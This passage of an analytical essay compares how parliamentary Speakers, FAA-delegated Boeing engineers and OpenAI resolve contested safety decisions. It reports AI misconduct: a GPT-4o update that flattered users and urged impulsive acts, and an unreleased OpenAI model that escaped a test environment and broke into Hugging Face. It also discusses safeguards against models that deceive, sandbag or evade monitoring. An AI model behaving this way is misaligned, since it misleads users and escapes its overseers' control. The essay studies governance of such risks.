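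Two older Australian cases show why the vote that convention requires matters more than whether the Speaker gains from it. In 1931 members tied on whether the House, rather than the Speaker, should decide on expelling a journalist from the press gallery. Speaker Norman Makin voted No and kept the power for himself, but an impartial Speaker would have voted the same way, because there was no majority for taking it from him. In November 1913 Speaker Johnson reported a member for disregarding his authority. The House tied on suspending the member, so that motion also lacked a majority until Johnson voted Aye.

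### Speakers with a party

Canadian Speakers keep some ties to their party, unlike British Speakers, who leave theirs. Canadian Speakers almost always come from the governing party. They stay away from its private meetings and avoid partisan statements, but they still raise funds and campaign for their own seats.

Peter Milliken, a Liberal who was Speaker under Liberal governments, broke two well-known ties. In September 2003 the opposition proposed a motion that marriage should remain the union of one man and one woman and that Parliament should take "all necessary steps" to preserve that definition. The cabinet opposed it. To win over some government members, an opposition member moved to delete the part about necessary steps, and the House split 134 to 134 on the amendment. Milliken voted No "on purely procedural grounds", as Earnshaw and Vellacott recount in *The Casting Vote*. The full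 motion then failed by 132 to 137.

In 2005 the House tied on the second reading of a budget bill. Milliken voted Aye, which sent the bill on to committee and kept the government in office.

Milliken voted No once and Aye once, each time as the convention required. Both votes also suited his party, so party loyalty could explain them just as well. A better test is a tie in which the convention requires a vote against the party's interests.

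In late 2005, the New Brunswick legislature tied on the second reading of an opposition health bill. Convention called for the Speaker, Bev Harrison, a member of the governing Conservatives, to vote Aye so that discussion could continue. According to the Maclean's article *Why the B.C. Liberals should suck it up and offer a Speaker*, Harrison voted No, refused to give a reason, and joined the cabinet some months later. The convention did not stop him, but it made his departure easy to see because everyone knew beforehand how an impartial Speaker would vote. The US Vice President has no such convention to break when voting with the party.

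### Why a stake has nothing to work on

A stake affects a decision by changing how someone uses their discretion. A person who hopes for a promotion may find one side's arguments a little more persuasive, perhaps without noticing. Speakers who vote by convention need to know what stage the question has reached, how it is worded and whether the House can discuss it again, but they don't have to weigh each side's arguments. When those facts are clear, Speakers must cast the same vote whether they support or oppose the bill.

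A Speaker who votes by convention reveals nothing about their own opinion, so it is pointless to lobby them or to reward or punish them for the result. This is also why Trelawny could call the loss of his bill a matter of etiquette. People behave differently when they think the Speaker is free to choose. Before the Australian no-confidence tie of 1913, the press speculated about what Johnson would do. He felt obliged to assure members that nobody had approached him about it, except once on the floor of the House.

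Casting votes made by convention still favor one side or the other. Leaving a bill in its existing form usually helps whoever wrote it, which in most parliaments is the government, but a tie at third reading defeats the government's bill. Members can learn in advance which side the convention favors at each stage, and this does not change with the person in the chair. The convention also prevents a Speaker who knows the subject well from using that knowledge.

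### Thirteen ties in British Columbia

The convention developed for rare ties, but in British Columbia ties became routine. The New Democratic Party (NDP) won 47 of the legislature's 93 seats in October 2024, and one of its members, Raj Chouhan, served as Speaker, which left 46 votes on each side.

Commentators noticed the problem right after the election. Political scientist Stewart Prest told Global News that the Speaker had a more partisan role than usual because of the seat numbers. Political analyst Ryan Painter pointed out in the Western Standard that a Speaker is not supposed to cast the deciding vote on a bill about to become law.

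In *Casting the Deciding Vote in British Columbia's 43rd Parliament*, Chouhan reports that he and the other presiding officers cast 13 deciding votes in the 2025 session, 11 of them in the last week of the spring sitting. Canada's federal House of Commons had needed 11 such votes in more than 158 years.

In committee, the casting votes followed the convention. Members proposed numerous amendments to Bill 14, on renewable energy permits, and Bill 15, on faster approval of infrastructure. Chouhan writes that the Chair's casting votes defeated all of them, including one from a minister. In that case the Chair applied the convention against the government's own side, which did not happen in any of Milliken's votes.

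The final votes were harder to reconcile with the convention. On 28 May both bills tied 46 to 46 at third reading, with every opposition party against them. Chouhan voted Aye each time, although Denison's principle required a No, and both bills passed.

The Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's own manual, *The Speaker*, gave him some justification. It calls a tied third reading a "difficult dilemma". It suggests that an Aye may seem easier to defend because it reflects members' decisions at earlier stages. It also notes that authorities elsewhere favour a No, which leaves a future majority free to decide, and that a defeated bill could return in a later session.

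Chouhan made the first of these arguments in the chamber. According to the official record, he voted for each bill because it had passed earlier stages with a majority. This is a weak reason for an exception, because nearly every bill that reaches third reading has already won a majority, and the argument would let a Speaker pass almost any of them. He added in his article that the committee had not amended the bills. But the Chair's casting votes had helped keep them unamended, and clause 15 of Bill 14 had survived only because of one of those votes.

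Chouhan's stronger reason was that the government had declared both bills matters of confidence. If either had failed, the government would have been expected to resign or seek an election, and Chouhan thought that a Speaker should not cause this alone. He cited Milliken's 2005 budget vote as a precedent, but Milliken voted at second reading, where the ordinary convention required an Aye anyway. A closer precedent is a 2004 vote in Saskatchewan, where Speaker Myron Kowalsky broke a tie in favour of the government's opening programme and said that only a majority should defeat the government on a question of confidence.

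In November 2025 the province's premier, David Eby, staked his government on a bill to speed up a northern power line, which passed third reading 47 to 46 with Chouhan's vote (Global News' *Speaker’s vote gets northern power line through B.C. legislature by slimmest margin* (2025)). Early in 2026 the House tied on a motion to advance the budget. Chouhan said that confidence "should not be decided at the sole vote of the chair" and voted Aye, but his vote still decided the motion in the government's favour. Vaughn Palmer, a Vancouver Sun columnist, concluded that the NDP could now win every vote (Palmer (2026), in *Speaker breaks tie to advance NDP's mess of a budget*).

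Opponents in May 2025 mostly criticized things other than the casting vote. The Tyee (2025) reported on the controversy over the two bills and the government's decision to cut off debate. In the chamber, opposition members raised points of order about a colleague who had voted remotely, but not about the casting vote.

Scholars had already disagreed over the principle in 2017, when the province faced a similar deadlock. Philippe Lagassé, a political scientist, told Maclean's that a Speaker from the governing side would have to depart from the conventional role to pass vital legislation, and he thought this would probably be necessary for the legislature to function. Lorne Sossin, a law professor, said that no rule prevented it. In Osgoode Hall Law School's *The voters did their work, now legislators must do theirs*, he traced the preference for the status quo to Denison's votes on two sensitive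 religious questions, and argued that it should not bind a Speaker on major policies where the parties' positions were clear.

Chouhan followed the convention in May's manual when voting on amendments but departed from it at third reading. He could give a reason for the departure, and he applied it consistently. But the exception always helped his own party, because only the government can make a bill a matter of confidence.

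### Room for choice inside the rule

Speakers can find precedents for opposite votes on the same kind of motion. In 1870 Canada's House of Commons tied on a three-month hoist of a bill that would have set an interest rate of 8 per cent. Speaker James Cockburn voted for the hoist, saying he wanted to keep the bill before the House. When a member asked whether it still was, Cockburn replied, to great laughter, that it would be next session. In 1889 Speaker Joseph-Aldric Ouimet voted against a six-month hoist of a bill on cruelty to animals, also to keep the question before the House. Earnshaw and Vellacott think that Ouimet followed the convention and that Cockburn probably voted for his own opinion.

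Australian practice has similar gaps. In May 1914 Johnson used his casting vote to carry one government bill through its first, second and third readings. On 30 May 1991 Speaker Leo McLeay voted to cut short the member who had moved a motion, and then voted against cutting short the member who seconded it. *Responsible government in the Dominions*, a survey of the British Empire's self-governing territories, had concluded that the principles of the casting vote were not "in any way fixed". The British Speaker admitted in 1976 that these principles can conflict, and that sometimes none applies. In those cases members must trust the Speaker to be fair, although the convention was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

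Speakers can also find it hard to decide what the existing position is. At third reading, it could be the law before the bill, which calls for a No, or the bill that has come through committee, which might justify an Aye. On a question of confidence, it could be the current government. Australian Speakers faced another version of this problem in 2012, when members tied on motions to disallow, or cancel, regulations. The Chair voted No to leave the law in its original form. But ministers make regulations without first winning a vote in the House, so the Chair preserved a position that no majority had chosen.

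The form of the motion can matter as much as its subject. In 1902 an Australian Speaker defeated an amendment by voting Aye. The Trinity College debate shows how this can happen under British procedure. An amendment to replace part of Fawcett's motion came before members as the question of whether the original words should stay, so an Aye was a vote against the amendment. A Speaker who follows the effect of a vote can cope with this. It is harder when the wording changes what a tie does. Even with members divided in exactly the same way, a No keeps the government in office if the opposition has moved that the House has no confidence in it, but brings the government down if it has asked the House to approve its budget as a test of confidence.

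Whoever words the question can therefore choose, within limits, which vote the convention requires. Parliaments are partly protected because the Speaker, who applies the convention, does not usually write the motion, and both sides can see the wording before they vote. An AI developer that writes its own safety policy and employs the person who applies it has neither protection unless it creates one.

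## Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the regulator

Before an American manufacturer can sell a new airliner, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the government's aviation safety regulator, must certify that the design meets its rules. The manufacturer's own employees do much of this work on the agency's behalf, while the company pays their salaries.

Certification by Boeing employees resembles AI evaluation more closely than a legislative vote does, because technical experts who work for the developer make the decisions. There is also better evidence about it than about most such arrangements. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, a US House committee obtained internal records from Boeing and the FAA. Congress then changed the rules, and an expert panel later examined how well Boeing's arrangements were working.

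### Who appoints and pays the delegates

A manufacturer has to show that its design meets the regulations, and the FAA has to find that it does. The FAA can delegate that finding to an employee of the manufacturer. While making the finding, the employee is legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

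The FAA used to choose its delegates one by one. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, and all dealt regularly with a supervisor at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created a system for authorising companies, and experienced companies then pick the delegates. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by its Democratic staff, describes this system at Boeing. The company appointed, paid and supervised about 1,500 delegates. They normally took their concerns to Boeing managers and advisers, who dealt with the agency. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

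An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that delegates used to know "we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't decide as the FAA would. Those earlier delegates may also have depended on a manufacturer for their pay, but the FAA had enough control over their careers to give them a competing stake.

The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and to keep new or safety-critical designs for its own staff. In 2013, it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the aircraft's approval, it had delegated 79 of 91.

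When the FAA's own specialists object, FAA managers, not the delegates, make the final decision, and they may overrule the specialists. Boeing does not pay the managers' salaries, so any bias they had towards the company would have to come from somewhere else.

### The rudder cable on the 737 MAX

A failing jet engine can throw fragments through its casing. In 1989 fragments from the tail engine of a DC-10 cut the hydraulic lines that powered the plane's rudder and other controls, and 112 people died when the plane crash-landed in Sioux City, Iowa. FAA regulations require manufacturers to minimise this danger. On the 737, fragments could damage the cable that controls the rudder.

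The FAA had accepted this risk on the previous generation of 737s. But in a 1997 paper, its staff told Boeing they believed the flight controls should have more backup and separation near the engines. They did not yet require this, but warned that new engines would lead them to review their position. Although the MAX had new engines, the agency offered Boeing a way in 2016 to show compliance without changing the design. At least six FAA specialists refused to agree to it.

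Their refusal led to a formal safety review. A four-member oversight board asked a panel of four other engineers and two managers to investigate. In January 2017 the panel concluded that the proposed method did not meet the minimum level of safety in the regulations, and the board agreed. The responsible FAA manager replied that the deciding authority had considered the board's recommendations and found that staff had followed all rules, orders and procedures. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

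According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, at least 18 FAA officials had recommended against this outcome, including 13 technical experts and four managers. The committee accepted that management had the right to overrule them but criticised it for not giving a substantive and persuasive rebuttal. Much of this account comes from Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who sat on the oversight board. He had a stake in the board's recommendation because he helped make it, but the committee also published FAA documents from the review.

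This was not a tie. The manager addressed whether staff had followed the process, but the specialists had asked whether the cable was safe enough. Speakers also give procedural reasons for their votes, but their convention determines which way to vote, whereas the FAA could have followed its procedures and still rejected the cable.

The default should have favoured the specialists, because Boeing needed a finding that its design complied. If the FAA had withheld one, the company would have had to change the design or find a better argument. The manager's decision therefore changed the result, as a Vice President's Yea does on a tied bill.

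### Lightning protection on the 787

More than half of Boeing's 787 is made of carbon-fibre composites, which conduct electricity poorly. Boeing originally put copper foil on part of the wing to spread the current and heat from a lightning strike, which could otherwise ignite the fuel inside. In late 2018 the company decided that the foil was unnecessary and stopped using it. It made about 40 sets of wings without the foil before it sought or received FAA approval.

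On 22 February 2019 the FAA office that oversaw Boeing rejected the removal of the foil because its experts thought it increased the risk of a fuel tank igniting. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA management reversed the decision. In a June memo, an FAA employee objected that managers were also handing a related safety assessment to Boeing because the agency couldn't keep up with the company's delivery schedule.

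One FAA official told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that Boeing was gaming the system. By the time Boeing told the agency about the change, it had already finished wings and could argue that a refusal would force it to scrap them and lose millions of dollars. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, saw nothing wrong with this. He said manufacturers could build whatever they wanted at their own financial risk, as long as they did not deliver it without approval. Boeing delivered none of these aircraft before the FAA approved the change.

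Both descriptions can be true. Boeing chose to take the risk, but the cost of a refusal then put pressure on the managers who had to decide. An AI company can create similar pressure by announcing a release date before its evaluators finish. The committee's account includes little about the technical case for removing the foil, so it is better evidence of the pressure on Boeing's managers than of whether the wings needed the foil.

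### Decisions and doubts that stayed inside Boeing

In an earlier dispute over the 787, FAA managers left the decision to Boeing's delegates. An FAA engineer had proposed a steel container around the aircraft's lithium batteries in case they caught fire. Collins testified that managers did not support the proposal, and that the delegates then decided the batteries could meet the FAA's conditions without the container. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s produced fire and smoke. The FAA grounded the fleet and then required a steel container. This is the only one of the three disputes in which later events tested the decision, and they supported the engineer.

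Delegates can also affect a decision by not telling the agency about a problem. In 2016 a Boeing delegate questioned whether MCAS, the automatic flight-control system later involved in both 737 MAX crashes, could activate repeatedly. A test pilot had struggled with this in flight. Boeing made minor adjustments but concluded that there was "No real requirement violation", and nobody told the FAA about the delegate's concern. Several delegates also knew that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. They did not report this to the FAA because no rule specifically required them to.

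### How many delegates felt pressure

In November 2016, while the MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed its delegates about "undue pressure". More than 520 took part, and 39 per cent of those who responded perceived potential undue pressure. Of that group, 80 per cent had encountered it more than once. Separately, 29 per cent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. In their comments, delegates mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion over their dual role as FAA delegates and Boeing's own experts.

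The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which received the results from a whistleblower, sometimes describes the 39 per cent as having "experienced" undue pressure, which is a stronger claim than that they perceived potential pressure. If Boeing had about 1,500 delegates at the time, only about a third answered, and people who had felt pressure may have been keener to reply or more afraid to, so the 39 per cent may not hold for all delegates. But even if none of the others had felt any pressure, 39 per cent of the 520 respondents is about 200 people, or roughly one delegate in seven.

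The survey does not show how many findings changed as a result, if any did. Two senior managers of the MAX programme knew about the survey but did not accept that undue pressure was a significant problem. Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee that 97 per cent of those surveyed understood how to report such pressure, but a delegate who knows the procedure may still be afraid to use it.

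FAA staff also reported outside pressure. Between October 2019 and February 2020 a contractor surveyed the agency's aviation safety organisation, and 1,814 of its 7,147 members responded. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56 per cent of respondents thought external pressure, such as pressure from industry, interfered with safety decisions. The crashes may have made them more critical, but their answers are consistent with the rudder cable and lightning disputes, in which managers who did not work for Boeing sided with it.

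### What Congress changed in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over who does it. Under the U.S. Code, the agency must individually approve anyone a company selects as a design delegate from 2022 onwards, normally within 30 days, and can't let the company do the approving. It can also withdraw approval at any time, for any reason it considers appropriate. Under the older system, the FAA once took more than three years to remove a delegate whose work had concerned it.

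The company still chooses the candidates. The law requires each of them to be an employee, contractor or consultant of the company, or to work for one of its suppliers. The FAA gained the power to remove a bad delegate, but the company kept its influence over delegates' pay and promotion.

Another section of the U.S. Code makes it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a delegate's work, with a civil penalty for each violation. Interference includes giving the delegate other duties that conflict with the role, as well as threats, harassment and other "blatant or egregious" behaviour intended to influence the delegate improperly. It is harder to show that a disappointing pay rise is interference, because a supervisor can usually give another reason for it.

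The FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2023) covered some of these quieter methods. It counted changing a delegate's pay, duties, location or job security as interference if the company did so to punish them for reporting a concern about interference. Companies had to survey all delegates anonymously each year about unreported interference. They also had to allow delegates to contact FAA staff without restriction, which would have let the delegate who worried about MCAS bypass Boeing's managers.

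Under the same policy, the company investigated complaints against itself, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that nobody should judge their own case. The FAA limited this by requiring the company to report each allegation within two business days and by reviewing the company's conclusions.

### What the expert panel found in 2024

The 2020 Act also created an expert panel, which reviewed Boeing between March 2023 and February 2024. Its members conducted more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of company documents. By then Boeing had moved the management of its delegates away from the engineers whose designs they judged. The panel found that this change reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but did not end them, particularly in decisions about salary and furlough ranking.

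Some delegates told the panel that after someone raised a concern about interference, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not asked for. Some engineers officially had new supervisors but still reported to their old ones. Supervisors who controlled a delegate's pay also took part in the annual audit of that person's work for the FAA. The panel asked Boeing for measurements showing whether its reforms were working, but the company did not provide any.

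FAA staff also described cases in which Boeing and the agency's managers had reached agreements that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's own delegates, without consulting either group. The panel does not say how many such cases there were. Boeing would have had little reason to seek such an agreement unless the delegates had decided against the company. If they had, they did so despite their stake in its success, and government managers overruled them.

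The panel recommended that FAA managers consult the oversight team before deciding a disputed question. This would keep managers from agreeing privately with the company, but it would not have changed the rudder cable decision, in which the agency heard its specialists at length and then overruled them. Requiring the agency to answer their technical objections in writing would have been more useful there.

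The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. The panel had given Boeing six months to produce an action plan, but FAA head Mike Whitaker shortened this to 90 days, according to remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee.

### How Boeing regained some authority

Airworthiness certificates confirm at the end of production that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing them for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. From 29 September 2025 Boeing could again issue certificates for some of these aircraft, alternating weekly with the agency. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly.

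The alternating weeks also let the FAA compare Boeing's delegates with its own inspectors. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported comparable production quality findings whichever group issued the certificates. It gave Boeing back the power to issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026.

This is encouraging evidence about routine checks, although Boeing presumably knew which weeks were its own and could have taken more care during them. It is weaker evidence about disputes like the one over the rudder cable. An inspector can check whether a finished aircraft matches an approved design, but experts may reasonably disagree about whether the design is safe enough to approve.

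### Whether expertise requires insiders

Defenders of delegation argue that a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft best and that no agency could hire enough people to make every finding itself. Aviation regulators around the world use manufacturers' employees for these reasons. Defenders can also point to the safety record of US airlines, which had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018 while operating more than ten million flights a year.

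That record shows that flying can be very safe under extensive delegation, but not that delegation made it safe. It also leaves out the 737 MAX crashes because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian, though those crashes still count against the American system that certified the aircraft.

The history of MCAS partly supports the argument about expertise. Boeing's delegates noticed problems that an outsider might have missed, but the FAA could not use knowledge that never reached it. The argument therefore depends on delegates being able and willing to tell the agency what they find.

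In the rudder cable and lightning decisions, FAA managers overruled agency specialists who understood the questions and had reached a conclusion. A lack of expertise therefore does not explain the decisions, and hiring more specialists would not have helped unless managers had to give specialists' objections more weight.

The shortage of staff is a better argument, since 24 engineers could not have repeated the work of 1,500 delegates, but the government decides how many engineers to employ. In February 2017, a month before the MAX's approval, unions representing FAA staff warned that the agency planned to cut its engineers' role in overseeing certification by 60 per cent. They wrote that expecting a company with a large financial incentive always to make the right findings "contradicts human nature". The unions also had a stake, because their members' work was at risk, but the later survey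 and the panel's interviews gave their warning some support.

Even if the FAA needs company engineers, the company does not have to control their careers. The 2020 reforms left delegates' pay with the manufacturer, and a little over three years later the panel found that the manufacturer could still use pay to punish them. The agency could instead set delegates' pay, protect them from furlough while they serve, and bill the manufacturer. AI companies have begun to try another approach by giving outside evaluators access to their systems and staff.

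## OpenAI's decisions when testers, metrics or rules were in conflict

When staff at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disagree about a model, someone at the company usually makes the final decision, whereas a government agency had the last word when experts disagreed about whether a Boeing aircraft was safe enough. Some details of two disputed OpenAI decisions are public. In April 2025 the company released an update that some of its testers had doubts about. In February 2026 it released a model after interpreting one of its safety rules in a way that critics rejected.

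### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made five major changes to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in about a year. It began releasing a new version on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. As well as flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

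By Sunday staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday 28 April began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it. Staff ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. They also ran safety evaluations, mostly to see whether a malicious user could do harm with the model. Expert testers talked to it, a step that staff call "vibe checks". The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of other users.

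The offline results generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and a week later called this the wrong decision. It does not name the person who made the decision.

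Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the user trial over the testers. The user trial was also weaker evidence than it looked. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes probably made the model more sycophantic, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's A/B tests, including this trial, also rely on such ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval did well in them. Only the testers were in a position to notice this problem, though the two good results may have seemed like strong evidence for release despite the testers' unease.

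OpenAI also had a commercial stake in the trial results, because it sells a chatbot and wants people to like and use it. Even if everyone acts in good faith, such a stake can influence a decision by affecting what the company chooses to measure, before there are any results to weigh.

There is a reasonable case for the launch. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that models often feel odd during development, that working out what is wrong with them can be very hard, and that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky. If OpenAI had held back every update that a tester found strange, it might have released very few. This episode is famous because it went badly, and OpenAI gives no figure for how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so outsiders can't tell how reliable those doubts usually are.

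But OpenAI could have waited while somebody worked out what the testers had noticed, much as the Speaker votes for further discussion. The delay would have done little harm because ChatGPT already had a working model. OpenAI could fairly reply that the update was easy to withdraw, and that it did so within days. That is a good reason to tolerate some doubt before a release, but it doesn't help a user who followed the model's bad advice over the weekend.

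### New rules on blocking a launch

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, including hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and flaws in its personality. Before that, it had mostly used its tests for hallucination and deception to track progress. It now committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

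Under the new procedure, somebody has to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. This is an improvement, because a launch no longer goes ahead by default when testers have only vague doubts. But OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object, or how strongly, to block a launch. The person who approves it is supposed to weigh both kinds of evidence, so a manager who saw the April results again could follow the procedure and still release the update.

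A firmer rule might let any two expert testers delay a launch for a week. The company would then only have to count objections, as the House of Commons counts votes. Some delays would be unnecessary, but waiting a week to update a product that already works does little harm.

### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has a more formal procedure for much larger dangers. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* is dated 15 April 2025, nine days before the GPT-4o update. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" threshold and a more serious "Critical" one.

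Before a release, staff run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. If it has, the group also judges whether the planned safeguards reduce the risk enough. It can then recommend release, further tests or stronger safeguards.

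The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision. That person can reject the group's recommendation, accept the remaining risk or decide without the group's participation. OpenAI added that the group has no power to "filibuster", the Senate's term for blocking a decision by prolonging debate. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members to renewable one-year terms and chooses its chair.

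The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions. It can demand reports and review the decisions, which the board can reverse. This is the strongest check in the framework, because the chief executive can't overrule the board. But OpenAI does not require the committee to approve a model before release, so a doubtful model that the chief executive approves will be released unless the board intervenes.

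OpenAI set no voting rule for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and no default for a split. The nearest provision is that the chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". OpenAI does not limit this power to ties, so the chair could apparently side with a minority, which the US Vice President cannot do in the Senate. Whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on "holistic judgment", and if the group splits evenly, the chair can choose either answer and the chief executive can then overrule the chair.

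OpenAI records the group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations. They can also report suspected violations. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for releasing a major model, but it does not promise to publish dissent within the group, so outsiders could mistake a divided recommendation for a unanimous one.

The group also depends on the staff who prepare its evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

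### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that can carry out long programming tasks. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. The dispute was about which safeguards the High rating required.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had deployed GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its framework required. These protect against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. It had concluded from its tests that the model lacked this ability. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI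 May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) sets out both positions.

The disputed wording is in a table in the Preparedness Framework. For models rated High in cybersecurity, one column describes the risks and the next lists the safeguards. The safeguards column calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale internal deployment and does not mention autonomy. The words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" are in the risk column, where they introduce the danger that a model could get past OpenAI's controls and monitoring.

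The critics read the requirement as unconditional and the phrase about autonomy as only helping to explain why it exists. A second table gives this reading some support, since its entry on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model has "High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories".

OpenAI can answer that each safeguard is meant for a particular risk. The framework does not list misalignment safeguards for models rated High in biology, which suggests that in cybersecurity they address the additional risk from autonomy, which is absent in models without it. The entry in the second table could also apply only to models with long-range autonomy, since that is its subject. The critics' reading would have required a misalignment report even for earlier models, because OpenAI was already treating several of them as High in biology.

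An appendix to the framework supports the critics' reading. It lists ways to show that safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. One is to show that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, and the suggested evidence is a test of long-range autonomy. OpenAI would have had little reason to list this as a way of meeting the requirement if models that lack autonomy were already exempt from it.

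OpenAI could therefore have accepted the requirement and used the same test results to satisfy it. The Safety Advisory Group would then have had to judge a written report on the evidence, its limitations and the remaining risk. Nobody has to write or judge such a report if the requirement doesn't apply.

### When a company interprets its own rule

OpenAI acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous, but it also decided what the wording meant. A company in that position can choose any plausible reading, and it will usually have a commercial reason to prefer the least demanding one, though its staff may sincerely believe that reading is correct. The framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for overseeing compliance, but the group's members are company leaders, so they have a stake in the answer too.

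Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule for its safety policy, under which the stricter of two plausible readings applies until the company changes the text. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to produce the misalignment report in February 2026, whichever side had the better argument. The rule would also give the company a reason to write more clearly.

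OpenAI's interpretation also depended on its own judgement, based on its own tests, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Fortune (2026) reported that the incident raised new questions about OpenAI's compliance with the same safeguard.

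The incident shows a weakness in a safeguard that applies only once the company has found a model to be autonomous. If the company underestimates a model's autonomy, the safeguard will be missing when it is needed. The incident involved a different model, so it does not show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so state officials could challenge a developer's interpretation of its own framework if they thought it was wrong. In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that went beyond legal requirements. OpenAI may still be the only one with the authority to decide what its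 promises about those extra practices mean.

Even so, a rule that a company interprets for itself can have some effect. Under the 2025 framework, if a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified good enough safeguards. In August 2026, after finding that its model Astra might be at that level, the company took the costly steps of pausing about two weeks of training and putting its largest training run on hold. The requirement to halt development may have been harder to avoid because its wording was much clearer than the wording about autonomy.

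But OpenAI itself decides when it has specified good enough safeguards, and it can change the rule. Constantin reports that on 18 August OpenAI announced it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. Two weeks later OpenAI rated Astra Critical and described the safeguards for its release.

OpenAI had a respectable reason for the rewrite, and it had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. The timing is still awkward because the chief executive, who decides on releases, also has the final say over changes to the framework, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. A company could reduce the temptation to change a rule for one model by applying any looser version only to models whose training begins after the change.

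### Required reviews and safety cases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, gives a fuller description of how the company handles its most capable models. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence isn't good enough, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, and the board's committee still has oversight.

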